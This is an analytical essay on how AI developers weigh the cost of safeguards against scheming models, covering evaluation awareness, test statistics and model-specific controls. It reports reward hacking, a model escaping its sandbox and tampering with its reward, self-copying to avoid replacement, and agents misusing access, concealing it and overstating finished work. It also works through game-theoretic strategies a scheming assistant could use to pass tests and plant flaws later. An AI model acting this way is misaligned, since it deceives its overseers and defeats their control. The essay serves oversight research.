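A pause in training may also delay a release by less time than the pause lasts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Much of the effort also had little to do with schemers in particular. Anthropic used its April freeze largely to fix training environments that rewarded cheating, and flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems of some kind. A company that expected only mild misalignment would want those fixes too.

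Too little caution also costs money. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. That estimate excludes the new security work, the damage to Hugging Face and any loss of trust.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She thinks a fixed delay is the wrong thing to measure. The delay would instead depend on how far a developer's safeguards had fallen behind its models, and a developer whose safeguards had kept up might hardly need to stop.

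### When a careful developer falls behind

A single two-week delay probably won't decide a race. But a developer with a three-month lead will lose it after six or seven models if it loses two more weeks than its rival on each one. The main argument against very burdensome safeguards concerns what happens once that lead is gone.

Anthropic relied on this argument when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, drops that commitment. Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one stops to add safeguards while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability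 to do safety research at the frontier. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The arithmetic can work out that way. Suppose for simplicity that only the leading developer's model can cause a catastrophe. Let *L* be the chance that the careful developer leads, *c* the risk from its model, and *r* the risk from its rival's:

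Total risk = L × c + (1 − L) × r

With *r* at 10%, and invented values for the rest:

| Careful developer's safeguards | Chance it leads | Risk from its model | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 4% | 5.8% |
| Moderate | 65% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Very costly | 40% | 1% | 6.4% |

Although the very costly safeguards produce the safest model for the developer, they result in the highest total risk to the world. They would reduce total risk relative to ordinary safeguards if the developer kept at least a 47% chance of leading.

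The result depends heavily on how careless the rival is. If the rival's risk were 5%, the very burdensome safeguards would reduce the total risk from 4.3% to 3.4%, even with the same loss of lead. So the argument works only if the rival is much more dangerous than that, and every developer has a motive to believe this about its rivals. The formula also leaves out the risk from whoever comes second. A careless developer may cause a catastrophe from second place, in which case that risk exists whether or not the careful one slows down.

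Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument and it can't yet match them. "Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case the argument is about. Version 3.4, dated July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

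The change matters more for some safeguards than for others. For models that might plausibly sabotage their successors, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the models won't, and it expects to keep meeting this standard itself. For models that could drastically accelerate AI research, it recommends treating much of the key evidence as suspect because the models may have manipulated it. That is close to worst-case design, and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee safety on its own for these models.

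In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought, since a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund initially viewed the rewrite rather negatively but came to see it more positively, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep.

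They also point out that the arithmetic omits the signal a pause sends. A company that pauses at its own expense gives a credible sign that it thinks the danger is serious, which might prompt governments or rivals to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment is unlikely to have the same effect.

Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused important work without waiting for a rule that bound everyone. These two leading developers could evidently tolerate short pauses, at least when both were pausing at around the same time. It is much less clear that either would accept a six-month pause alone, and Axios named market pressure as one factor in how long such efforts would last.

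### Making the cost common, or making it smaller

If every developer has to adopt the same safeguard, adopting it puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. Shared standards can partly achieve this. The Frontier Model Forum publishes common practices for its members, and Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same rules on isolation and monitoring. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it doesn't promise to delay while it catches up. Voluntary standards are least effective with developers who would skip the safeguard, since they can decline to join.

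Legal duties apply more widely. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the duties they describe under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice are to report on risks, which a rival can do without buying 20% more computing. Williams and Freund conclude that if competition is really the obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. In August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

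Developers can also reduce the cost they need to share, because many safeguards against a schemer also protect against human attackers. OpenAI designed its safeguards for Astra to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. During its spring security work, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. Those measures hinder spies, dishonest employees and misaligned agents.

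The cost of worst-case design includes only spending the company wouldn't otherwise make. If it would spend 12 of its 20 units on protection against people anyway, the extra cost is 8, and the break-even chance of a schemer in the earlier example falls from 0.4% to about 0.13%. Some measures also help a careful developer stay competitive. A careless rival can close the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights, so security that prevents the theft helps the developer keep its lead. But some safeguards against a scheming model do less to protect against people. For example, reading a model's written reasoning for hidden plans won't catch a thief who never uses the model.

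Commitments can also reduce costs over time. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim of the original policies was to be a "forcing function", making any developer who wanted a more capable model work urgently on the safeguards it required. Anthropic's misuse filters were partly a result of that pressure. The forty-fold saving suggests that a safeguard's initial cost may be a poor guide to its later cost.

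Human checking is the burden least likely to shrink this way. Some AI safety researchers worry about a developer with a lead of about three months who needs its AIs to do decades of difficult conceptual work before a reckless rival catches up. Fitting 25 years of work into three months requires a hundredfold speed-up, and fitting in 125 years requires a five-hundredfold one. If people must spend one hour checking every ten hours' worth of work, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, however fast the AIs are. These researchers conclude that the developer would have to stop checking most of the work and hand over to AIs it had good reason to trust, preferably weaker ones that would be worse at scheming.

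The example's inputs are guesses, as people sympathetic to the argument admit. If the work needed only a tenfold speed-up, careful checking might be feasible after all. But the example does show that worst-case design could become impractical when a developer urgently needs a great deal of work that people can't check quickly. The company with a coding agent and a shopping website isn't in that position.

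### Could treating models as adversaries make them adversarial?

Worst-case design may have another drawback. Language models learn from text, which now includes a lot about AIs that deceive their developers, some of it written by people who design safeguards. A model might learn from this that AIs normally deceive their developers.

Two sets of experiments give the worry some support. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained one group of models on invented documents claiming that Claude often games its rewards, and another on invented documents claiming that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. The first group became more inclined to game their rewards, and the second group became less inclined. Further standard training removed the most severe behaviour.

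In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much text about AI behaviour each one was trained on. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more likely to choose misaligned actions in test questions, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

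The effect appears to be real, at least in small models answering questions about what they would do. It is much less certain that the effect includes a lasting plan in a large model at work. The experiments also tested what models read, not how developers restrict them. A developer can deny an agent permission to delete records without suggesting that anyone thinks it is an enemy.

Training practices probably deserve more of the concern, since penalising whatever a monitor catches can teach a model to evade the monitor. When Anthropic added a new monitor to its training environments in the summer, it modified the design so that it would not reward evasion. In the spring, it had discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. In the three days of training it discarded in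 February, the model had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests that rewarding cheating can do a lot of damage even without stories about evil AI. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the production models Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as severely.

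Inoculation prompting may limit this damage. In one test described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating where the prompt had asked for it, and the model did not learn to cheat.

Most of the remedies cost much less than a 20% computing overhead. A developer can filter detailed accounts of its safeguards out of the training data, which also keeps those details from a model that might be scheming, and add text about AIs that behave well. It can also keep some monitors out of the reward signal. None of this requires looser permissions, and a developer who loosened them in the hope of seeming more trusting would give up a protection whose effect it understands for one whose effect nobody has yet measured.

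## Can propensities be measured well enough to relax the assumption?

A company that puts the chance of a schemer somewhere between 0.2% and 5% can hold off on its most expensive safeguards until it has a better estimate. The obvious way to get one is to give the agent many test jobs and count how often it does something harmful. This works fairly well if the agent isn't scheming, but if it is, the result depends mostly on whether it can tell a test from a real job.

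### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose the company runs its coding agent on 1,000 test jobs and finds no harmful changes. If the agent does harm in a fraction *p* of jobs, independently each time, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became very unlikely, and usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

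p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. An agent at that rate would make about 30 harmful changes in 10,000 real jobs.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful changes in 10,000 real jobs, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the upper bound, but even a much lower rate can matter. An agent that does harm once in 10,000 jobs would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, and would still have a 63% chance of doing harm at least once in 10,000 real jobs. To bring the bound down to one harmful change, the company needs about three clean tests for every real job it plans to give the agent. That is feasible for an agent that does a few hundred jobs a year, but not for one that does millions.

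Counting passes and failures also discards information, because it treats a test the agent almost failed the same as one it would never fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability that the model responds to each prompt with the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities from the model directly. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones tend to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

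Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts. The worst prompt in a typical hundred produces the behaviour one time in 10,000, and the worst in the whole thousand does so one time in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, so ten times as many prompts multiplied the exponent by 0.75. The method assumes that the next tenfold increases will do the same:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the worst prompt |
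|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest values instead of two, and the statistics of extreme events give them a theoretical reason to expect the pattern. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

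A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but it is much better than no warning. The method requires test prompts that resemble the prompts in real use, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires that the agent have a nonzero probability of misbehaving on some of those test prompts. If an agent recognised every test and behaved perfectly, the measured probability would be zero for every prompt, and there would be nothing to extrapolate from.

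### When the agent chooses its own rate

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work out how much a developer can learn from a clean test record if the AI deliberately chooses how often to fail. Their example is a coding assistant that might plant security flaws in the code it writes. Before testing, the developer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The developer runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if the tests reveal no planted flaws, and then uses it 10,000 times.

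Suppose first that a misaligned assistant has no strategy and plants a flaw in 1% of jobs. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. An aligned assistant always passes, so under this assumption a clean record is excellent evidence of alignment, lowering the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose the assistant plans, but can't tell tests from real use and remembers nothing between jobs. It has to choose one rate, *p*, for both. Kovařík and colleagues assume that it gains one point for each flaw it plants in real use, and nothing for writing secure code or for not being released. Its average score is then

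(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

The first part is the assistant's chance of passing, and the second is the number of flaws it plants afterwards. A higher *p* raises the second but lowers the first. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate for the assistant is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, it has about a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, plants about 10 flaws.

A clean record now lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. Running more tests doesn't lower it further, because a misaligned assistant responds by planting fewer flaws, which keeps its chance of passing at about 37%. More tests do reduce the damage. An assistant that passes plants about 100 flaws when there are 100 tests, and about one when there are 10,000. Tests that an agent can't recognise therefore act partly as a deterrent.

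Finally, an assistant that always knows when it is being tested will pass every test and then plant a flaw in all 10,000 real jobs, so the developer learns nothing from the tests, no matter how many it runs.

Real agents will probably fall in between, getting clues only some of the time. Kovařík and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the agent either learns for certain whether a job is a test or learns nothing. They give no numbers, but we can use the payoffs above for an example. If 90% of the tests are recognizable and real jobs never are, the assistant behaves well in those tests, and only the other 100 or so limit how many flaws it plants. It then plants ten times as many flaws as before and is no more likely to fail.

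Clues that reveal real jobs are a bigger problem than clues that reveal tests. Suppose the assistant can never recognize a test, but one real job in a hundred contains something no tester could fake. It can plant flaws only in those jobs and still pass every test. With 1,000 tests, this is its best strategy once it can recognize more than about one real job in 1,000. Adding tests only strengthens its incentive to wait for those jobs.

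| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Flaws in 10,000 real jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws in 1% of all jobs | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Plans, and can't tell tests from use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Plans, and recognises 90% of tests | 37% | 27% | 100 |
| Plans, and recognises 1% of real jobs | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Plans, and always knows | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

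The 37% depends heavily on the payoffs. By the paper's general formula, if writing secure code in real use is worth more to the assistant than about a thousandth of a planted flaw, its best choice is never to plant any. If it instead loses a tenth of a point for each secure job, it plants flaws in about 9% of jobs and the tests will almost certainly catch it. The game also counts every flaw as equally valuable. A schemer that cares about one particular system could behave well in 9,999 jobs and plant a flaw in the remaining one, so an average of 10 flaws, or even of one, isn't necessarily reassuring.

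Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into their simple games. The games also assume that the developer recognises every planted flaw. If the assistant can pass off a planted flaw as an honest mistake, it can plant flaws in tests too. None of this requires the assistant to be conscious. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut their emissions only until the tests were over. Training might produce similar behaviour in an AI without anyone intending it.

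A thousand clean tests that the agent couldn't recognise would lower the company's chance of having a schemer from 2% to about 0.75%. That is still above the 0.4% break-even point for worst-case design in the earlier example, although a schemer that has to hold back would also do less damage. If the agent recognised every test, the chance would stay at 2%.

### Can models tell tests from real use?

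How much we can learn from a good test result therefore depends heavily on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have measured it in several ways, and the results sometimes conflict.

The simplest way to test whether models can recognize an evaluation is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange was meant to get a task done or to assess the model. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

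These scores measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted or acts on its conclusion. They also depend on the model answering honestly, which a schemer might not do. Some of the apparent skill may come from irrelevant clues. For instance, all the models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so Li and colleagues had to correct for which model wrote each transcript.

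The company also needs to know more than the average score. A schemer that waits for a safe opportunity needs to find only a few real jobs that couldn't possibly be tests, and a model that scores 0.76 overall might still find some.

A second approach is to read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being in a test. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did this for part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The rise happened during capabilities training, before any safety training, and none of the training tasks were about alignment. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model wasn't calling every task an alignment test.

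Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader habit they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the work, even if the task doesn't mention it. In one scenario that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7% between the end of capability training and the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. The habit seems rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies, though the two figures come from different models.

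The same ambiguity affects the figures for newer models. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is encouraging if the newer model noticed fewer tests, but worrying if it noticed as many and mentioned fewer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

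Recognising a test matters here only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning partway through. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such remarks. He also says that when Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that a reasoning model's remarks about being in a test have little effect on its behaviour.

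Both could be right, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one in passing and carry on as it would have anyway. The experiments on internal signals target recognition more directly, so they probably deserve more weight, though suppressing a signal for "this looks fake" may also change the model's behaviour in other ways.

Models' ability to recognise tests is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work in which this ability increased with model size. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three open models, telling each one that it was helping a real user. In all three cases, the reasoning version was more likely to suspect a test, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The reasoning versions noticed details such as an oddly well-organised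 specification, which the other versions took for ordinary work. Hobbhahn adds that at Apollo, when researchers removed examples of test awareness from the data for a short training run, it still rose during training.

### What a propensity score can predict

The company might still hope to learn something from tests that put an agent under pressure and score how often it gives in. PropensityBench, in which the safe tool keeps failing and a harmful one would work, is the largest such test described so far. Sehwag and colleagues wrote 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI copying or deploying itself without permission). They ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, including threats to the agent's survival, for a total of 5,874 tasks. Every model they highlight chose the harmful tool much more often under high pressure than under none. Among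 these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, at 79%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest.

A score like that doesn't say how often the agent would do harm at work. To estimate that, the company also needs to know how often real jobs resemble the test:

Harmful actions = real jobs × share with similar pressure × propensity under that pressure

If we treat the 79% as a simple frequency, an agent that faces comparable pressure in one real job in 1,000 would take about 8 harmful actions in 10,000 jobs. If it faces that pressure in one job in 100, it would take 79. An agent with a propensity of only 5% would take 50, more than in the first case, if it faced the pressure in a tenth of its jobs. Of the three factors, the benchmark measures only the propensity to act harmfully under pressure, and how often that pressure arises will differ from one company to the next.

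Scores are most useful for comparing models and for finding the conditions that make a particular model behave worse, such as harmless-sounding names for harmful tools. Even a bad score can mislead. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed it is in a simulation and concluded that its actions have no consequences. A model that can spot a staged dilemma could therefore behave better or worse in PropensityBench than in real work.

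PropensityBench at least makes models act, whereas many other tests only ask them what they would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to carry over to agents. In one of its examples, a model is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An actual agent in that position would read about the new version in a cheerful email, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would point out that it had a decision to make.

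They identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent. An agent takes in far more information, much of it irrelevant. It puts together its own sequence of actions instead of choosing from a list. It sees the results and adjusts, sometimes over many hours. The software around the model also gives it a memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how it reasons.

Some evidence suggests that a model's answers don't reliably predict its actions. Models that refuse a harmful request in conversation often carry it out when they run as agents, and in one experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Sehwag and colleagues also found a large gap between models' knowledge of safety policies and their behavior. The same criticism applies to some of the better work, since Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice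 questions to forecast power-seeking.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Psychologists face a similar problem with personality tests, so they check whether people who say they are outgoing actually go out more. The company could check for ordinary faults the same way, by asking the agent how often it would skip part of a job and comparing its answer with a few hundred finished jobs. It can't do this for attempts to sabotage the next model, because it has no examples to compare the answers with.

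### The case nobody can safely test

Joe Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty in giving an advanced AI safe motives. In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he separates situations that are safe to test from those in which an AI would have a real chance of escaping human control. Developers care most about the second kind, but testing an AI in one carries a real risk of catastrophe. If the AI takes control, nobody can correct the mistake and try again.

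The decisive case for the company might be the first night the agent helps train its successor, with access to every server and nobody watching. The company can test the agent on a copy of the servers, but the copy is safe because nothing important depends on it. A schemer that noticed this would behave well during the test.

People can be confident about things they have never tested. Carlsmith is sure that a close friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. An AI also needs to be safe only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. Developers can study an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can study a person, by running it through thousands of situations, changing one detail at a time, and seeing how each change in its training affects the results.

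With enough of this work, developers might learn to predict how an AI will behave in situations it hasn't met. Carlsmith imagines an AI that could do its tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power. Its developers have trained it not to press the button, and they want to be sure that it still won't when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could leave fans of several other teams out of its training, then test how it behaves with them. If it never presses the button in these tests, there is little reason to think it will with Dolphins fans.

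This is quite convincing for an AI that isn't trying to mislead anyone. A schemer, however, would not press the button with any group its developers chose to test, because it would be waiting for a better opportunity. Carlsmith therefore treats ruling out schemers as a separate step, and thinks it is probably the hardest one. He also expects the problem to get worse, because a more capable AI has a real chance to do serious damage in more situations, which leaves fewer where testing is safe.

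The strength of his argument depends on what the AI can access. An agent that can only edit a shopping website never faces a decisive case, so the company can count the agent's failures in real use.

### Realistic tests and evidence from inside the model

The best reply to Carlsmith is that a test only has to seem real to the AI. If a developer could convince an AI that it had a chance to escape when it didn't, the developer would learn how it behaves in that situation without risking a real escape. Carlsmith agrees that this would help a great deal but doesn't think anyone can rely on it, because testers would probably fail to fool an AI smarter than they are.

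Today's models aren't generally in that position, and testers have made some progress. One method, which Li and colleagues attribute to OpenAI, takes a real conversation, removes the model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. According to the Longterm Wiki, an unvetted reference site, OpenAI found far less awareness of being tested in tests based on real use than in its usual ones. The method may not remove every clue that the model is being tested. Even when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages in each conversation, the original model's style still affected how real the conversation looked. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the one being tested.

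A more basic limit of replaying real work is that the company can only replay jobs it has already given to some agent. If no agent has ever had unwatched access to every server, the company has no such job to replay and has to invent one.

Invented scenarios can also fail because they conflict with a model's false beliefs. Hobbhahn's team tried to convince OpenAI's o4-mini of something about its successor, but the model kept answering that its successor had to be GPT-5, and the team had to change the whole scenario. Other models get the date wrong. A tester may therefore have to make a scenario less accurate to make it convincing.

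The company can also make real jobs look more like tests, an option that Kovařík and colleagues mention briefly. In the example where the assistant could tell that one real job in 100 was real, it could pass every test and wait for such a job. If the company removed the revealing details from enough jobs to bring that rate below one in 1,000, waiting would no longer be the assistant's best strategy, and it would have to risk getting caught. This may be easier than building perfect tests, although it means withholding information that would sometimes help the assistant do its work.

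Evidence from inside the model could avoid some of these problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined, from four families, represent the difference between testing and real use somewhere in their internal layers. A developer with access to those layers can try to suppress that representation. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

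The company could use the same idea by running its tests twice, once normally and once with the signal suppressed. If the agent behaved much worse the second time, its clean record would provide very little reassurance. If it behaved equally well both times, the result would be somewhat reassuring, though the company might have suppressed the wrong signal or only part of the right one. Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had put the behaviour there themselves. Carlsmith expects methods like this to be useful but doubts that they will soon be thorough enough to rule out a schemer. He also thinks people may not be able to understand parts of a very advanced model's reasoning at all. In any case, most companies that use someone else's model can't look inside it.

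As with monitors, a model can learn to evade a detector that developers use in training. Hobbhahn worries that every remedy for test awareness might only make that awareness harder to see. Carlsmith thinks this is much more likely if a developer trains the model until it passes the detector than if the developer saves the detector for a final check.

How good would the evidence have to be? Suppose a set of tests would catch a certain share of schemers and never raises a false alarm. Let *m* be the share of schemers that it misses. If the chance of a schemer was *p* beforehand, then after a clean result it is

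pm ÷ (1 − p + pm)

| Share of schemers the tests would catch | Starting from 2% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 63% | 0.75% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 0.41% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.10% | 0.26% |

The 63% row comes from Kovařík and colleagues' game, for tests that the agent can't recognise. To reach the 0.4% threshold, the company needs tests that catch about 80% of schemers if it starts from 2%, and about 92% if it starts from 5%. It could combine several kinds of evidence, but a schemer that is good at recognising one kind of test is probably good at recognising others, so the company can't combine the catch rates as if the tests were independent. A clean result also covers only the agent's motives at the time of testing, and those may change once it is in use.

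Nobody knows what fraction of scheming models any existing set of tests would catch, because nobody has a collection of confirmed schemers to try them on. The closest substitute is to deliberately train models to scheme and see how many the tests catch. Carlsmith counts this among the more promising ways to study the problem. Models trained to scheme may be easier to catch than models that develop scheming on their own, so a company should treat the measured catch rate as an optimistic estimate.

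Developers already use test results to decide how closely to guard a model, and for many agents the results are good enough. If a schemer could do at most 50 units of damage, the threshold is about 40%, and a company whose initial estimate of the chance of scheming is 2% or 5% doesn't need to catch any schemers in testing to justify ordinary safeguards. It needs to know how often the agent skips work or breaks things by accident, which it can measure well by counting. If the threshold were 0.4%, the company would need a catch rate that no one has yet shown for any test, and the tests would have to work on the models most likely to recognise that they are being tested.

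## How would safeguards fitted to each model work?

A developer has to choose safeguards long before anyone can say what share of schemers its tests would catch. Under model-specific design, it makes the best estimate it can for each model, chooses safeguards to match, and decides in advance what would change its mind. The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure what the model could do with the access it will have. This largely determines *S*, the loss that extra protection avoids if the model is a schemer.
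2. Measure what the model tends to do, especially under pressure. This informs the estimated chances of mild and strategic misalignment.
3. Write down the assumed threat: the model's motives, its abilities and what it knows about its safeguards.
4. Adopt each safeguard that is worth its cost against that threat.
5. List the findings that would tighten or relax the safeguards.

### Two agents with the same abilities

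Suppose the company is considering two coding agents, Alder and Birch. They are equally good at writing software and finding flaws in it, and they would have the same access. The company gives each 1,000 test jobs on a copy of its systems, and its engineers read every log.

| In 1,000 test jobs | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the job correctly | 820 | 820 |
| Reported unfinished work as finished | 60 | 20 |
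| Used access that the job didn't call for | 0 | 30 |
| Concealed that it had done so | 0 | 5 |

Alder oversells its work three times as often as Birch, so a customer might well prefer Birch. But Birch sometimes goes beyond its instructions and hides it, which is much more worrying than overselling if the agent has access to important systems.

Before the tests, the company estimates a 2% chance that each agent is a schemer. It thinks the tests would have exposed about half of all schemers, so Alder's record lowers the chance that Alder is one to about 1%. It judges that a schemer would be three times as likely as any other agent to produce Birch's record, which raises the odds that Birch is one from 2:98 to 6:98, or a chance of about 5.8%.

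In the earlier example, tighter permissions broke even at a 0.125% chance that the agent was a schemer, and round-the-clock human review broke even at 3%. Both agents therefore get the tighter permissions, but only Birch gets the review. For Alder, the company writes better tests and asks at the end of each job whether the work is really finished. Skipping Alder's review saves 15 units but adds an average loss of 5, since Alder has a 1% chance of being a schemer that would do another 500 units of damage.

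The review might be worthwhile for Birch even if schemers didn't exist. If Birch behaves at work as it did in the tests, it will use access it shouldn't in about 300 of 10,000 real jobs. At a tenth of a unit each, the loss would be 30 units. A review that prevented two-thirds of that loss would save 20 units, which is more than the review costs.

The company then writes down what would change these decisions:

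| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Alder conceals an action during real work | Start round-the-clock review of Alder immediately |
| Either agent becomes much more capable, or gets access to more systems | Estimate *S* again before the agent does any more work |
| Either agent turns out to recognise most of the tests | Disregard its clean results and go back to the 2% estimate |
| A retrained Birch never misuses its access in 3,000 new tests that it can't recognise | Consider ending the review |

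One bad finding is enough to tighten a model's safeguards, but relaxing them requires a large set of good findings. This makes sense because wrongly ending the review of a schemer loses 500 units, compared with 15 for an unnecessary review.

OpenAI's monitoring rules already include a trigger like this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the rules covered training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities and extended the rules to everything Astra did with tools.

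A finding about behaviour can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole runs instead of single actions, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

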